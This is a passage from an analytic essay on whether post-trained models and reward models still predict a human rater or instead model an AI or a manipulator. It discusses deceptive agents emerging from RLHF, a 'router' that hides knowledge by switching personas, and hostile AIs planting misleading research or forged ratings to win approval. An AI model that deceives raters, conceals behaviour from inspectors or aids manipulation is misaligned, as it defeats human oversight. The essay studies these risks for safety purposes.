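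More fundamentally, a good fit to the formula doesn't show that a trained model still predicts authors, because the formula can describe any pair of language models under mild conditions. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) points out that any model counts as the reward-trained version of any other if the reward is *b* times the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a constant. The paper uses this to work out approximately which reward would turn Google's Gemma into Meta's Llama, although Llama doesn't descend from Gemma. Whether a trained model still predicts authors depends on how the network arrives at its answers and on what it does with pages unlike those in its training.

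Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways training could produce an agent. In one, RLHF starts with a model that predicts a very helpful agent, then discards most of the prediction and keeps only the part that searches for good actions. Penalizing drift from the original model, or mixing in ordinary text prediction, should make this less likely, because the model still has to predict everything else.

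The other story is about simplicity. A prompt supplies its condition without using any of the network's capacity, but RLHF has to store the condition in the network. Fully describing the right sort of helpful agent might take more space than describing a deceptive one, which needs only a simple goal and the ability to work out, when needed, what the raters want to see. If training favours the simplest network that earns high ratings, wherever it started, it might produce the deceptive agent. Hubinger and colleagues think the conditioning hypothesis is much more likely to hold if the starting point matters.

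### What a reward model represents

In RLHF, a reward model usually supplies the scores. Developers start from a language model, replace the part that outputs word probabilities with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability with a logistic function:

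P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for the rater. Suppose people preferred the month of parallel running to the overnight copy in 70% of comparisons. The best-fitting gap between the two plans' scores is about 0.85 points, whether each rater chooses parallel running 70% of the time or 70% of raters always choose it and the rest never do. Such disagreement is common. Korbak and colleagues report that raters agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons in two well-known RLHF projects. A reward model that the hospital trained on comparisons by Hugh and nine colleagues would predict a blend of their ten opinions, which might not match any one of them.

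A reward model also generates no text, so it can't be committed to a kind of author by its own first sentence. It could still contain an estimate of who is rating, because the language model it was trained from may be able to make one, or it could contain only a set of features that tend to accompany approval. The clearest evidence so far concerns what a reward model keeps from that language model.

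Christian and colleagues gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer. In earlier work, they had compared two reward models from the same developer with the same preference data. The one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", and the one built on Gemma to versions of "Love". The larger study found the same tendency across 54 wordings. Of the ten top-scoring words, Gemma-based models had on average five about love and relationships and none about individual achievement or freedom, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33. The original language models showed the same pattern before any reward training.

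The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same settings and data. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, but in the run the researchers followed most closely, it levelled off about a third of the way through. The two became close only after roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. Another team's reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its leanings.

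If Hugh's ratings trained two such predictors, their predictions could differ for reasons that have nothing to do with Hugh. The inherited leanings fade with more comparisons, roughly as a prior would, but the same pattern would appear if training left old associations between words in place. Christian and colleagues tested mostly one-word answers and did not vary the model's evidence about who was rating. Their results show that a reward model reflects more than its raters' choices, but they do not show that it represents a rater.

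### The persona selection model

Anthropic's persona selection model, from February 2026, gives the fullest account of how language models could still infer a source after post-training. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant, the character whose replies the model predicts. They ask what sort of character would give the rewarded answer to a question, and they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. They use this to explain emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

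A model can also learn about the Assistant from descriptions of it, without examples of its behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training on Pangolin included no examples of this. Documents about Hugh, and not only his ratings, could therefore change how a predictor of his verdicts models him.

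Marks and colleagues also draw on studies of models' internals. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a network's internal state into separate features, and an autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works on the post-trained version. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are active when people in the training text show these traits. If researchers strengthen one of these features, the Assistant shows the trait too. Other studies have found that internal directions for character traits, and one for the Assistant itself, exist before post-training.

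Two later studies suggest the same thing. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for four traits at successive stages in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, and used them to steer the finished chat model. Even directions from early in pretraining changed how strongly the chat model expressed those traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could read emotional content from the internal states of base models as accurately as from those of chat models, although post-training had changed how the states were arranged.

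Both studies present their results as support for the view that post-training elicits what is already there, but the results show less than that. If a direction from before post-training still works, post-training hasn't erased it but may have added other things. A classifier may also be able to read information that the network doesn't use to choose a character.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their own evidence. Features that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns later. If so, researchers would mostly find the reused ones, and the persona selection model would look better supported than it is. Post-trained models have some new features, many related to refusals or to responses to false information. One study estimated that these make up less than 1% of all features, but even a few could matter a great deal.

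### A coin that lands the way the Assistant prefers

In the strictest version of the idea, all fine-tuning is conditioning, so a post-trained model is still a pure predictor with different evidence. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong, and one of their reasons is closely relevant to predicting verdicts.

In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means an exercise about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off before the result, so the model has to predict how the coin landed. It assigned 88% to heads and 1% to tails. Over 50 variations, the post-trained model consistently favoured the result that led to the task the Assistant preferred, whichever side of the coin that was. The base model typically put the chance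 near 50%.

A coin has no author whose preferences could explain this, and the user's message is not in the Assistant's voice. The Assistant's preferences had changed a prediction about something other than the Assistant. If the same happens with ratings, a post-trained model that predicts Hugh's verdict would shift its prediction towards the verdict the Assistant would like him to give. Marks and colleagues did not test ratings, but their result is a reason to be cautious about using a chat model to predict anyone's approval.

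Much of the predictor remains after a language model is trained as an assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem.

### Agency outside the persona

Even if the Assistant is a persona, something else in the model might have goals. Marks and colleagues leave this open. By agency they mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring the preferred outcomes about. They describe a range of views:

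- The "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, is that the language model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves them.
- The "operating system" view is that the model only runs a simulation, and that any goals belong to the characters in it.
- The "router" view lies in between. Post-training creates a simple mechanism that chooses which persona speaks, and this mechanism can serve an aim that no persona has.

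Their example of a router has two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows only about events up to 2020. Suppose developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might use Alice for most questions and switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. Bob tells the truth when he says he doesn't know, so the system conceals something even though neither persona does. A predictor of Hugh's verdicts could switch between judges in the same way, and an inspector who examined only one of them might find nothing wrong.

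Marks and colleagues expect personas to explain most of the behaviour because a base model can already simulate people who pursue all kinds of goals, so post-training can easily reuse that ability instead of building a new one. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes. But networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, with no personas to draw on. The evidence on how much language models learn in post-training is mixed. In one study they struggled to learn new encryption schemes, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

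### The objection from heavy reinforcement learning

Developers now train many models at length on problems with answers that a program can check, and critics argue that this has made the persona account out of date. *How does reinforcement learning affect models* explains why the kind of training might matter. Supervised fine-tuning gives a model examples of an assistant to imitate, so it is natural to see it as choosing between characters the model already knows. It is not obvious that reinforcement learning works the same way. Hubinger and colleagues had a related worry that training a model on its own outputs departs further from ordinary text prediction than training it on more human text.

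*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the most detailed case. It accepts that persona theory works fairly well for current assistants but calls it incomplete even for them. A model that reasons at length before answering proposes several solutions, compares them with the question and picks one. Much of this process has nothing to do with character, though a persona can still affect which solutions the model proposes and picks. For instance, a friendly robot won't choose to kick aside a baby that sits between it and the coffee machine.

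In a comment, the essay's author argues that training weakens even this influence. Some of a model's attempts at a problem will be much cleverer than the rest. The parts of the network that model human thinkers fit the ordinary attempts best, because the training text contains so many ordinary thinkers. Reinforcement learning rewards the clever attempts, so it strengthens new parts that don't model anyone.

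Another commenter agreed that such training builds new machinery but denied that it brings new goals. They argued that the same training strengthens familiar traits, such as diligence, that the model still practises reasoning for whatever purpose the prompt gives it, and that developers can alternate this training with training on character. But they conceded that relentless reasoning towards a goal is typical of dangerous machines in fiction, so rewarding it might make the model more like those characters, in which case it would still infer a source, but a bad one.

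Neither side offers an experiment. Marks and colleagues say they didn't notice the persona selection model becoming a worse guide to behaviour in 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they didn't measure this. They also expect more post-training to weaken one of their arguments, that post-training teaches models little that is new. The OLMo result is closer to a test, because the old directions still worked after every stage of post-training, but it comes from a model far smaller than the ones the critics have in mind. A more direct test would be to show a model the same plan with different clues about who was judging, at several points during long reinforcement learning, and measure whether its predicted ratings still changed with the clues.

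*Role playing vs self modelling* objects to the persona account on different grounds. It argues that a model can't freely choose everything about itself, because its surroundings confirm some descriptions and contradict others. On the persona account, the Assistant is a role like any other, and a model could play John F. Kennedy in much the same way. But a model working as an assistant really does deal with users, Python interpreters and memory files. In Bayesian terms, these are part of the evidence about who is writing. If a prompt asks such a model for Hugh's rating, that request is weighed against all the signs that the writer is an AI.

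## When the predicted judge is an AI

In an early test by Hubinger and colleagues, a language model appeared to predict that an AI had written the text it was continuing. They gave text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, the heading "The future of AI", and it generated a short, bland essay about lost jobs and possible misuse. When they added "This article was written by", the model continued with "an AI writer".

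When the same words came directly under the heading, with no essay before them, the model predicted "Sophia" instead, so it didn't seem to predict an AI author for every article on this subject. The essay may have changed the prediction because it read like AI output. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a line naming the author so late in an article might occur mostly in articles by AIs.

One example is weak evidence, and the researchers note that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, which might have taught it to call itself an AI. The researchers reproduced the result on the same day but later got different outputs from the same prompt, even with the model set to always choose the most probable next word. Something about the model must have changed in between.

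If a predictor of Hugh's ratings made the same inference, it would estimate the score an AI would give. That AI doesn't have to be hostile. The hospital's review tool would favour the overnight copy because it finishes sooner. Hubinger and colleagues think it is fairly safe to predict what humans write, even unusual humans, but they do not extend this view to AI systems, especially future ones.

They expected the problem to grow. As AIs write more text, the prior probability that any given page came from an AI rises. AIs also get better at producing what people ask for. For example, suppose a user asks for "an exceptionally strong chess game". In 1990, such a game would most likely have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer.

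A request for excellence makes the predictor more likely to model an AI only on tasks where AIs do better than people. Asking for the most thorough review of the overnight copy ever written favours an AI, because software can check every record and Hugh can't. Asking for Hugh's plain opinion of the copy doesn't have this effect, because no AI can give his opinion better than he can.

### How much text AIs now write

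Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured how far the prior may have moved. They ran two automatic AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training. The pages came from 71 snapshots taken from January 2019 to August 2026. The researchers estimated the detectors' error rates from labelled texts and from pages that predate the spread of language models, and corrected for them.

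An estimated 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 11.6% on the few hundred most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected ones, which include small businesses and personal sites. Pages in English had more AI text than pages in other languages, and .gov and .edu sites had less than .com sites.

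In the worked example of Hugh, the AI and the manipulator, the AI had a prior of about 1%, and the predicted approval on an ordinary review form was 0.105. If the AI's prior were 24% instead, with the difference taken from Hugh's share, the mixture formula would give 0.22, more than double the original prediction, even with nothing unusual on the form.

The share of web pages that contain AI text is only a rough guide to this prior, though. Developers filter the web before they train on it, and a training set also includes years of older text. Visokay and colleagues count a page as AI text even if a person wrote it and a language model only revised it, so the opinions on the page may still be human. A hospital's internal reviews are also not web pages, and the share of them that contain AI text could be anywhere from none to most, depending on whether the hospital uses drafting software.

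### Naming an author from one text

A model can weigh an AI against a human author only if it can tell their writing apart. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (November 2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text* that recent models do this very well when asked. They gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples.

One task was to decide whether a human or an AI had written a document. On 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Its accuracy matched that of Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector built for the purpose. The ability is new. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged the authorship of the prose correctly 55% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94%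  of the time.

Desai and colleagues also asked where a text's ideas came from, as distinct from its wording. This matters for verdicts because Hugh might read the review tool's recommendation and type it into the form in his own words. In the 860-document sample, when an AI supplied the ideas and a person wrote the prose, Fable 5.2 detected the AI's role in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64%, and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. When a person had the ideas and an AI wrote the prose, all three credited the ideas to a human at least 95% of the time.

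A second task was to name the laboratory behind an AI text. The researchers had 34 models from 11 laboratories write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Opus 5.5 named the right laboratory for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of those from the other eight. Fable 5.2, the best model on those eight, reached 35%. It named the exact model for about 11% of all the texts. Several models attributed nearly all of Kimi K3's texts to Claude, possibly because Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, had trained it on Claude's outputs. A predictor could therefore be confident that an AI wrote a review but wrong about which AI, and so wrong about what that AI would approve.

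The third task was to name individual people from material that included actual verdicts. One of the researchers had access to 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, yet Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. On another set of private reviews, it named the right reviewer for 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the meta-reviews, which summarise other reviews and are much shorter. Hugh's rating form, with a number and perhaps one line of comment, would give a model even less evidence.

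Accuracy also depended on how much the model already knew about the author. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of the stories by people it said it knew well and none of the 91 stories by writers it did not know. Hugh runs a hospital's computer systems and may never have published anything. Unless the predictor has trained on his reviews, it could probably tell that a human wrote a review, but not that it was Hugh.

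Dates could mislead the models. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date before 2022. When it used this argument on texts that an AI had written from human ideas, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, three leading models changed almost none of their answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed its answer about the source of the ideas for 30 documents, 29 of them from human to AI.

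Desai and colleagues asked the models an explicit question and let them reason about it. They did not test whether a model that predicts a rating first works out who is rating. Models are able to do this, and training to predict text encourages it, but a model might still not do it when someone simply asks for Hugh's score.

The results also bear on a related worry of Hubinger and colleagues, that a model might come to believe it is predicting its own output. Almost any continuation would then be a correct prediction, because whatever the model predicted would become its output. If a predictor treated Hugh's rating as its own, 0.2 and 0.9 would be equally accurate. Hubinger and colleagues expected this to be a problem if models were better at recognising AI text than at writing text that passes for human. The November results show that leading models recognise AI text almost without error.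 Experiments in which models play customers and survey respondents show how well the models imitate people.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular person, given information about them. An approval predictor has to do something similar for Hugh. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest direct test of digital twins. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, economic preferences, reasoning and other subjects. The person and the twin then answered the same new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes and 1,784 participants.

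The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 has an accuracy of 0.83. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. For comparison, they ran the same model with less information or none.

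| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy was 0.748, but it did nearly as well without any information about the person. Peng and colleagues describe the model's uninformed answer as a prior that the personal information shifts too little. On average, the twins' answers were closer to the model's uninformed answers (0.175 of the scale away) than to those of the people they were supposed to represent (0.252 away).

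This could mean that the twins were answering as an AI, but that depends on whom the uninformed answers represent. A model that receives no description might answer as itself or as an average person, and we can't tell which from the distance between two sets of answers.

The direction of the errors is more informative. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their humans were, and they rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. They also gave ideas lower creativity ratings for coming from humans. An AI judge might well have such opinions, and an approval predictor that shared them would underrate plans by Hugh's own staff. But the twins also rated people as fairer and more trustworthy than their humans did. Peng and colleagues suggest that such leanings could come from the training text, from human feedback or from the developer's standing instructions. Any of these could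 give a model a mistaken picture of people without the model treating the respondent as an AI.

On questions with correct answers, the twins also tended to answer perfectly where people made mistakes. They failed to reproduce two well-known effects in which people's choice between two options changes when a third is added. An AI giving its own answers would produce these results, but so would an AI that tried to predict a person's answers and failed to account for what that person doesn't know. The twins reproduced one human bias in the textbook version of the experiment but not in a new version, probably because their training data included descriptions of the original.

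Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, provide evidence against an AI source. They described each of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 per country, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, which then answered 15 questions about attitudes. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer for people with the same profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers.

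The models exaggerated the differences between kinds of people. Among real people, the profile accounted for about 19% of the variation in answers. On the same scale, it produced more than three times as much variation in Gemini's answers and more than twice as much in GPT-5-mini's. Even a model that gave, for every profile, the exact average answer of the real people who fit it would not have exceeded the human figure. The profile should have made little difference if the models had been answering as an AI, so their answers do not look like those of an AI speaking for itself.

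Suchecki and Florès also found that each model shifted its answers by its own constant amount, regardless of the profile. The shift could reflect the model's own opinions, or just a mistake about Europeans in general. In the hospital, this error would show up as predicted ratings that are too high for every reviewer, whereas a caricature would lead the model to predict that Hugh hates downtime because heads of systems are supposed to hate it.

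Two other evaluations found a similar weakness at the individual level. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built personas from Dutch survey panel members' earlier answers and tested them on later ones. The personas came closer to the overall distribution of answers, especially on stable attitudes, but predicted individuals poorly. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in a personality questionnaire for someone after reading that person's writing. Many models' answers stayed close to the population's average or to the model's own default, although GPT-4 did better on some traits. Only a model that falls back on its own default could be answering as an AI, since falling back on the population's average means representing the individual too vaguely.

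### Simulated users who talk like assistants

Developers often test customer-service agents on language models that play the customer. These simulated users show clearer signs of being AI, at least in their manners. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared them with real people on the same kinds of task. People's messages were short 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. The simulated customers were also more uniformly polite, volunteered more information and rarely got angry.

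This made the agents look better than they were. They succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers, but in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. An approval predictor with the same bias would predict approval too often. It might predict approval for an agent that loses a ward's files, as long as the agent apologises and promises to restore them.

In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), people wrote an average of 9 words per message, while an ordinary simulator wrote 55. The simulator was formal in 75% of cases, compared with 2% for people. Across 19 such features, the simulator's behaviour overlapped with the human distribution by an average of 56%. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of simulated users' messages and 20% of people's. But its simulated and human users wrote messages of similar length, so simulated users are not always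 more verbose than people.

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) calls this a "Utopian Tendency". Its simulated users relied heavily on phrases like "Could you" and "May I ask", while real customers were blunter and more emotional, particularly about failed deliveries. Such polite phrasing is typical of chatbots, so the simulations look more like an AI in a customer's place than the survey answers did.

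A model that writes an impatient customer's lines in the style it learned in post-training may still have represented the customer correctly. In that case the fault is in the wording, and a predictor that outputs only a number might not have it. But if the predictor writes a comment before the number, the assistant-like comment becomes part of the text it bases the rating on, and the rating may be the one an assistant would give.

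Better instructions and training can remove some of these habits. In *Lost in Simulation*, telling the simulated users to be less polite narrowed the gap for some of the groups where it was widest. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, a method that generated more realistic personas raised the overlap with people from 56% to 79%. *TRACER* (2026) trained a small model to simulate users in customer-service dialogues. Its judges objected that other simulated users made none of the typing errors and false starts of real people and gave away too much information at once, but they raised these objections much less often about the trained model. These results don't identify the original cause, because more information about how customers write would help both a model that had taken the customer for an AI and one that had a poor idea of customers.

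### People who calculate too well

Predictions about gambling choices allow a cleaner comparison because rationality has a precise standard there. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict which of two gambles people had chosen in 9,831 problems from an earlier experiment. A typical problem offers $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. By the rational standard, the right choice is the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

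When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this standard, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. GPT-4o therefore overestimated how closely people follow the standard. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with what people chose.

One explanation is that the model was predicting an AI's choices instead of the person's. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the choices itself, as a participant would, its choices correlated with expected value at 0.90, almost as strongly as its predictions of other people's choices did. Newer models also choose rationally by default. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a standard psychological model of risky choice to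 the decisions of people and language models, and the leading reasoning models were relatively close to a perfectly rational chooser.

But people make the same mistake about each other, and psychologists have long found that they interpret others' behaviour as more rational than it is. In a second task, Liu and colleagues had models infer someone's preferences from a choice among sets of objects. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those that human participants had drawn from the same choices. A model that learned about people from human writing could have picked up this habit, and the writing may have added to it, since editors remove mistakes from books and articles before publication. On this explanation, the model predicts a human judge who behaves as people imagine other humans do.

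Step-by-step reasoning also made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4o's predictions correlated with expected value at only 0.28, and a similar model, GPT-4 Turbo, sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether. If the models simply treated the chooser as a rational AI, they should have predicted rational choices even without the reasoning. The reasoning itself may have caused the error. After computing both expected values, a model may be less likely to predict that someone would choose the lower one.

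Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose. It predicted less rational choices for monkeys than for humans, and its monkey predictions matched actual human choices better. GPT-4o could therefore represent a chooser who doesn't maximise expected value, so its error about people didn't come from being able to predict only its own choice.

### Judges that prefer AI writing

Language models now often grade the work of other language models, so an approval predictor's training data may include an AI's verdicts. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) briefly reviews several studies of these judges' preferences. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that model judges prefer their own writing. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) traced this to a preference for text the judge can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues (2025) found that judges favour models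 related to them by training data or descent. Tutone and colleagues (2026) found that a judge of creative writing preferred the typical style of AI text to the unpredictability of human stories.

If Arthur writes his proposals with the same language model that predicts Hugh's ratings, such a preference would raise the predicted rating of anything Arthur proposes. The size of the preference matters more to Hugh than its cause. But the preference is only indirect evidence that the model is predicting an AI's judgment instead of Hugh's, because a person who asks a model which of two stories is better is asking for the model's own opinion. If the same preference appeared when the model was asked which story Hugh would choose, its prediction would be coming from the wrong source.

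Post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, and Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether it also makes the model favor predictable writing when it acts as a judge. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through each stage of post-training. The models from all stages wrote very short stories, 1,389 in total, and each model judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured predictability as the average log probability that a language model assigned to each token of the text.

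The writing changed as expected. Measured by a model from the other family, the post-trained stories were 7 to 9% less surprising than the base model's for OLMo-2 and about 24% less surprising for Zephyr. The judging hardly changed. When judges were asked which story was better, no post-trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point in the best estimate. The experiment used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out some growth, but the upper limit was about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

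Training did change the judges in other ways. When asked which story was more creative, most of them became more influenced by where a story appeared on the page, and longer stories won more often. Both base models nearly always judged a real story more creative than its own words in random order, but the post-trained judges no longer did so reliably, and one picked the scrambled words 87% of the time. All of them passed the same check when asked which story was "better". The wording of a rating form can therefore determine whether a model's verdict is meaningful, no matter whose judgment it represents.

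The negative result is narrow. The models in both families had only 7 billion parameters, and no judge read a story by its own family, so the experiment did not test whether judges favour their own family's work. The stories in each pair also came from different stages of training, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for predictable stories from a preference for stories by less or more heavily trained models. The researchers tried to build pairs that differed only in predictability, but the less predictable stories were too often incoherent. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that a judge automatically acquires a strong preference for the kind of text it was trained to write.

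### Telling an AI source from a poor model of people

A predictor can give the same wrong number whether it is modeling an AI judge or modeling people poorly. Suppose Hugh would approve 10% of plans like the overnight copy, a typical AI reviewer would approve 60%, and a model predicts 35% for Hugh. The model may have given half the weight to an AI reviewer, or it may represent only Hugh and overestimate his leniency.

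Evidence about who filled in the form should distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the form now includes details that are four times as common on human reviews as on AI reviews, such as a typing error and a complaint about the canteen. If the model had given equal weight to a human and an AI, both the AI's weight and the predicted approval would fall to 20%. If the model had only misjudged Hugh, the predicted approval should stay near 35%.

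The predicted rating might move for other reasons, since a typing error could suggest that Hugh was tired and careless. To check for this, the same details should also go on forms about plans that Hugh and the AI would rate alike. A change in the weight the model gives to the AI can't affect those ratings, so if they move too, the model is inferring something about Hugh from the details.

A model could also correctly treat the judge as human and still fill gaps in its knowledge with its own preferences. The coin that landed the way the Assistant preferred suggests that this can happen. To test for it, a researcher could tell a model that leans towards fast plans that the hospital's AI reviewer strongly favours slow, cautious ones. The model's prediction should move towards the cautious plans if it gives weight to the possibility that the AI reviewer filled in the form, but should continue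 to favour the fast ones if it is projecting its own preferences onto Hugh.

Researchers have already used a similar design in a guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. People commonly guess between 22 and 33, while perfectly rational players who expected the same of each other would all say 0. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) tested how a model's guess changes when its opponents are humans, other AIs or AIs like itself. The same comparison would work for ratings. A researcher could ask the model for Hugh's rating of a plan, an AI's rating, its own rating and the rating on an unsigned form. If the answer for Hugh was close to the AI's and far from his real ratings, the model would be attributing an AI's judgement to him. If it gave distinct and accurate answers for Hugh and the AI but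 matched the AI on the unsigned form, it would already be able to predict Hugh well and would only need better evidence that he was the judge.

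## When the predicted judge is a manipulator

A manipulator chooses ratings for their effect, so a 0.9 from him carries no information about what he thinks of the plan. An AI reviewer that favours quick plans, by contrast, still gives its own opinion of them. A predictor may reproduce the manipulator's ratings because it infers that he wrote the page, because he controls the records it learns from, or because it gives some weight to its data coming from a simulation he runs. Experiments in which trained agents corrupted their own feedback bear on the second possibility. The first and third rest almost entirely on argument.

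### A report written to be believed

Once a good predictor gives much of the weight to a manipulator, as it did for the forty-page assessment of the overnight copy, it has to predict what he would write. The contractor who wants a way into the patient records, for example, would point out a few small faults in the plan, recommend sensible fixes and give it 0.85, because readers trust a review that contains some criticism more than one that only praises. The better the predictor models him, the more its output resembles the work of a careful reviewer.

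This can happen even if the predictor has no hostile aim of its own. Hubinger and colleagues consider a purely predictive model, which chooses each output because it is the most likely one, not to make later predictions easier. Such a model would not try to take over computers for its own purposes, but its output could help bring about a takeover if it were predicting an agent that would attempt one.

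The manipulator wouldn't have to do much either. A future hostile AI could simply publish research that would mislead people if a present-day predictor showed it to them early. Not every hostile AI would do this, but the manipulation can work if the predictor gives weight to some that would.

That weight depends on several conditions holding at once. Suppose the predictor assigns these invented probabilities: 1 in 10 that a hostile AI exists, 1 in 100 that such an AI would care about misleading this hospital, and 1 in 1,000 that it would have prepared this particular assessment. The product is one in a million, about the same as the chance that the page came from Hugh in the earlier example. The ordinary AI reviewer, at about 1 in 10,000, would then have 98% of the weight. An astonishing document suggests a deceptive author only if no honest AI could plausibly have written it.

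Hubinger and colleagues expect the danger to increase when users ask for documents from further in the future. Powerful hostile AIs are more likely to exist by then, so a less surprising request is enough to make the predictor treat one as the document's author. This limits what such predictions can achieve. Predicting future research is fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to exist by then, but in that case the world was probably going to be safe anyway. Otherwise, the predictor may produce the research a hostile AI would write.

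Adding praise to a prompt can raise the probability a model assigns to the text coming from a manipulator. Hubinger and colleagues consider a prompt with news reports that some method of building safe AI works. A model that is unsure about the method should become more confident in it, but a model that is certain the method fails should infer that the reports are mistaken or manipulative.

A favourable audit of the overnight copy could have the same effect. Suppose 1% of auditors are manipulators who praise every plan. The rest are honest and always praise a safe plan, but mistakenly praise an unsafe one 2% of the time. If the predictor gives the plan a 50% chance of being safe, a favourable audit has about a 2% chance of coming from a manipulator. If it gives the plan only a 0.1% chance of being safe, the chance of a manipulator rises to about a third, and an honest mistake accounts for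 most of the remaining probability.

The evidence for this route is indirect. The early OpenAI model attributed an essay to "an AI writer", but not to a deceptive one. The spread of AI text that Visokay and colleagues measured makes an AI author more probable, but most of that text may not be meant to manipulate anyone. Hubinger and colleagues base their case for a deceptive author on an argument about probabilities, not on an experiment in which a model predicted one.

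### Records that somebody else controls

A predictor that attributed every page to a human would still be exposed to manipulators. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a hostile AI could get people to write what it wants, and a contractor could do the same. He might mislead Hugh about the overnight copy, press him to approve it before a deadline, or log in as Hugh and enter 0.9 himself. In each case the file would contain 0.9, so a predictor that output 0.9 would have made no error. Asking Hugh in private could expose the pressure or the forgery, but not the deception, because he would believe the rating he gave.

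A more capable predictor can be worse at predicting Hugh's considered judgement here. A weak predictor that has learned only that Hugh dislikes risky plans might predict 0.2, which happens to match that judgement. A stronger one might infer from the surrounding emails that the contractor has won Hugh over, and predict 0.9.

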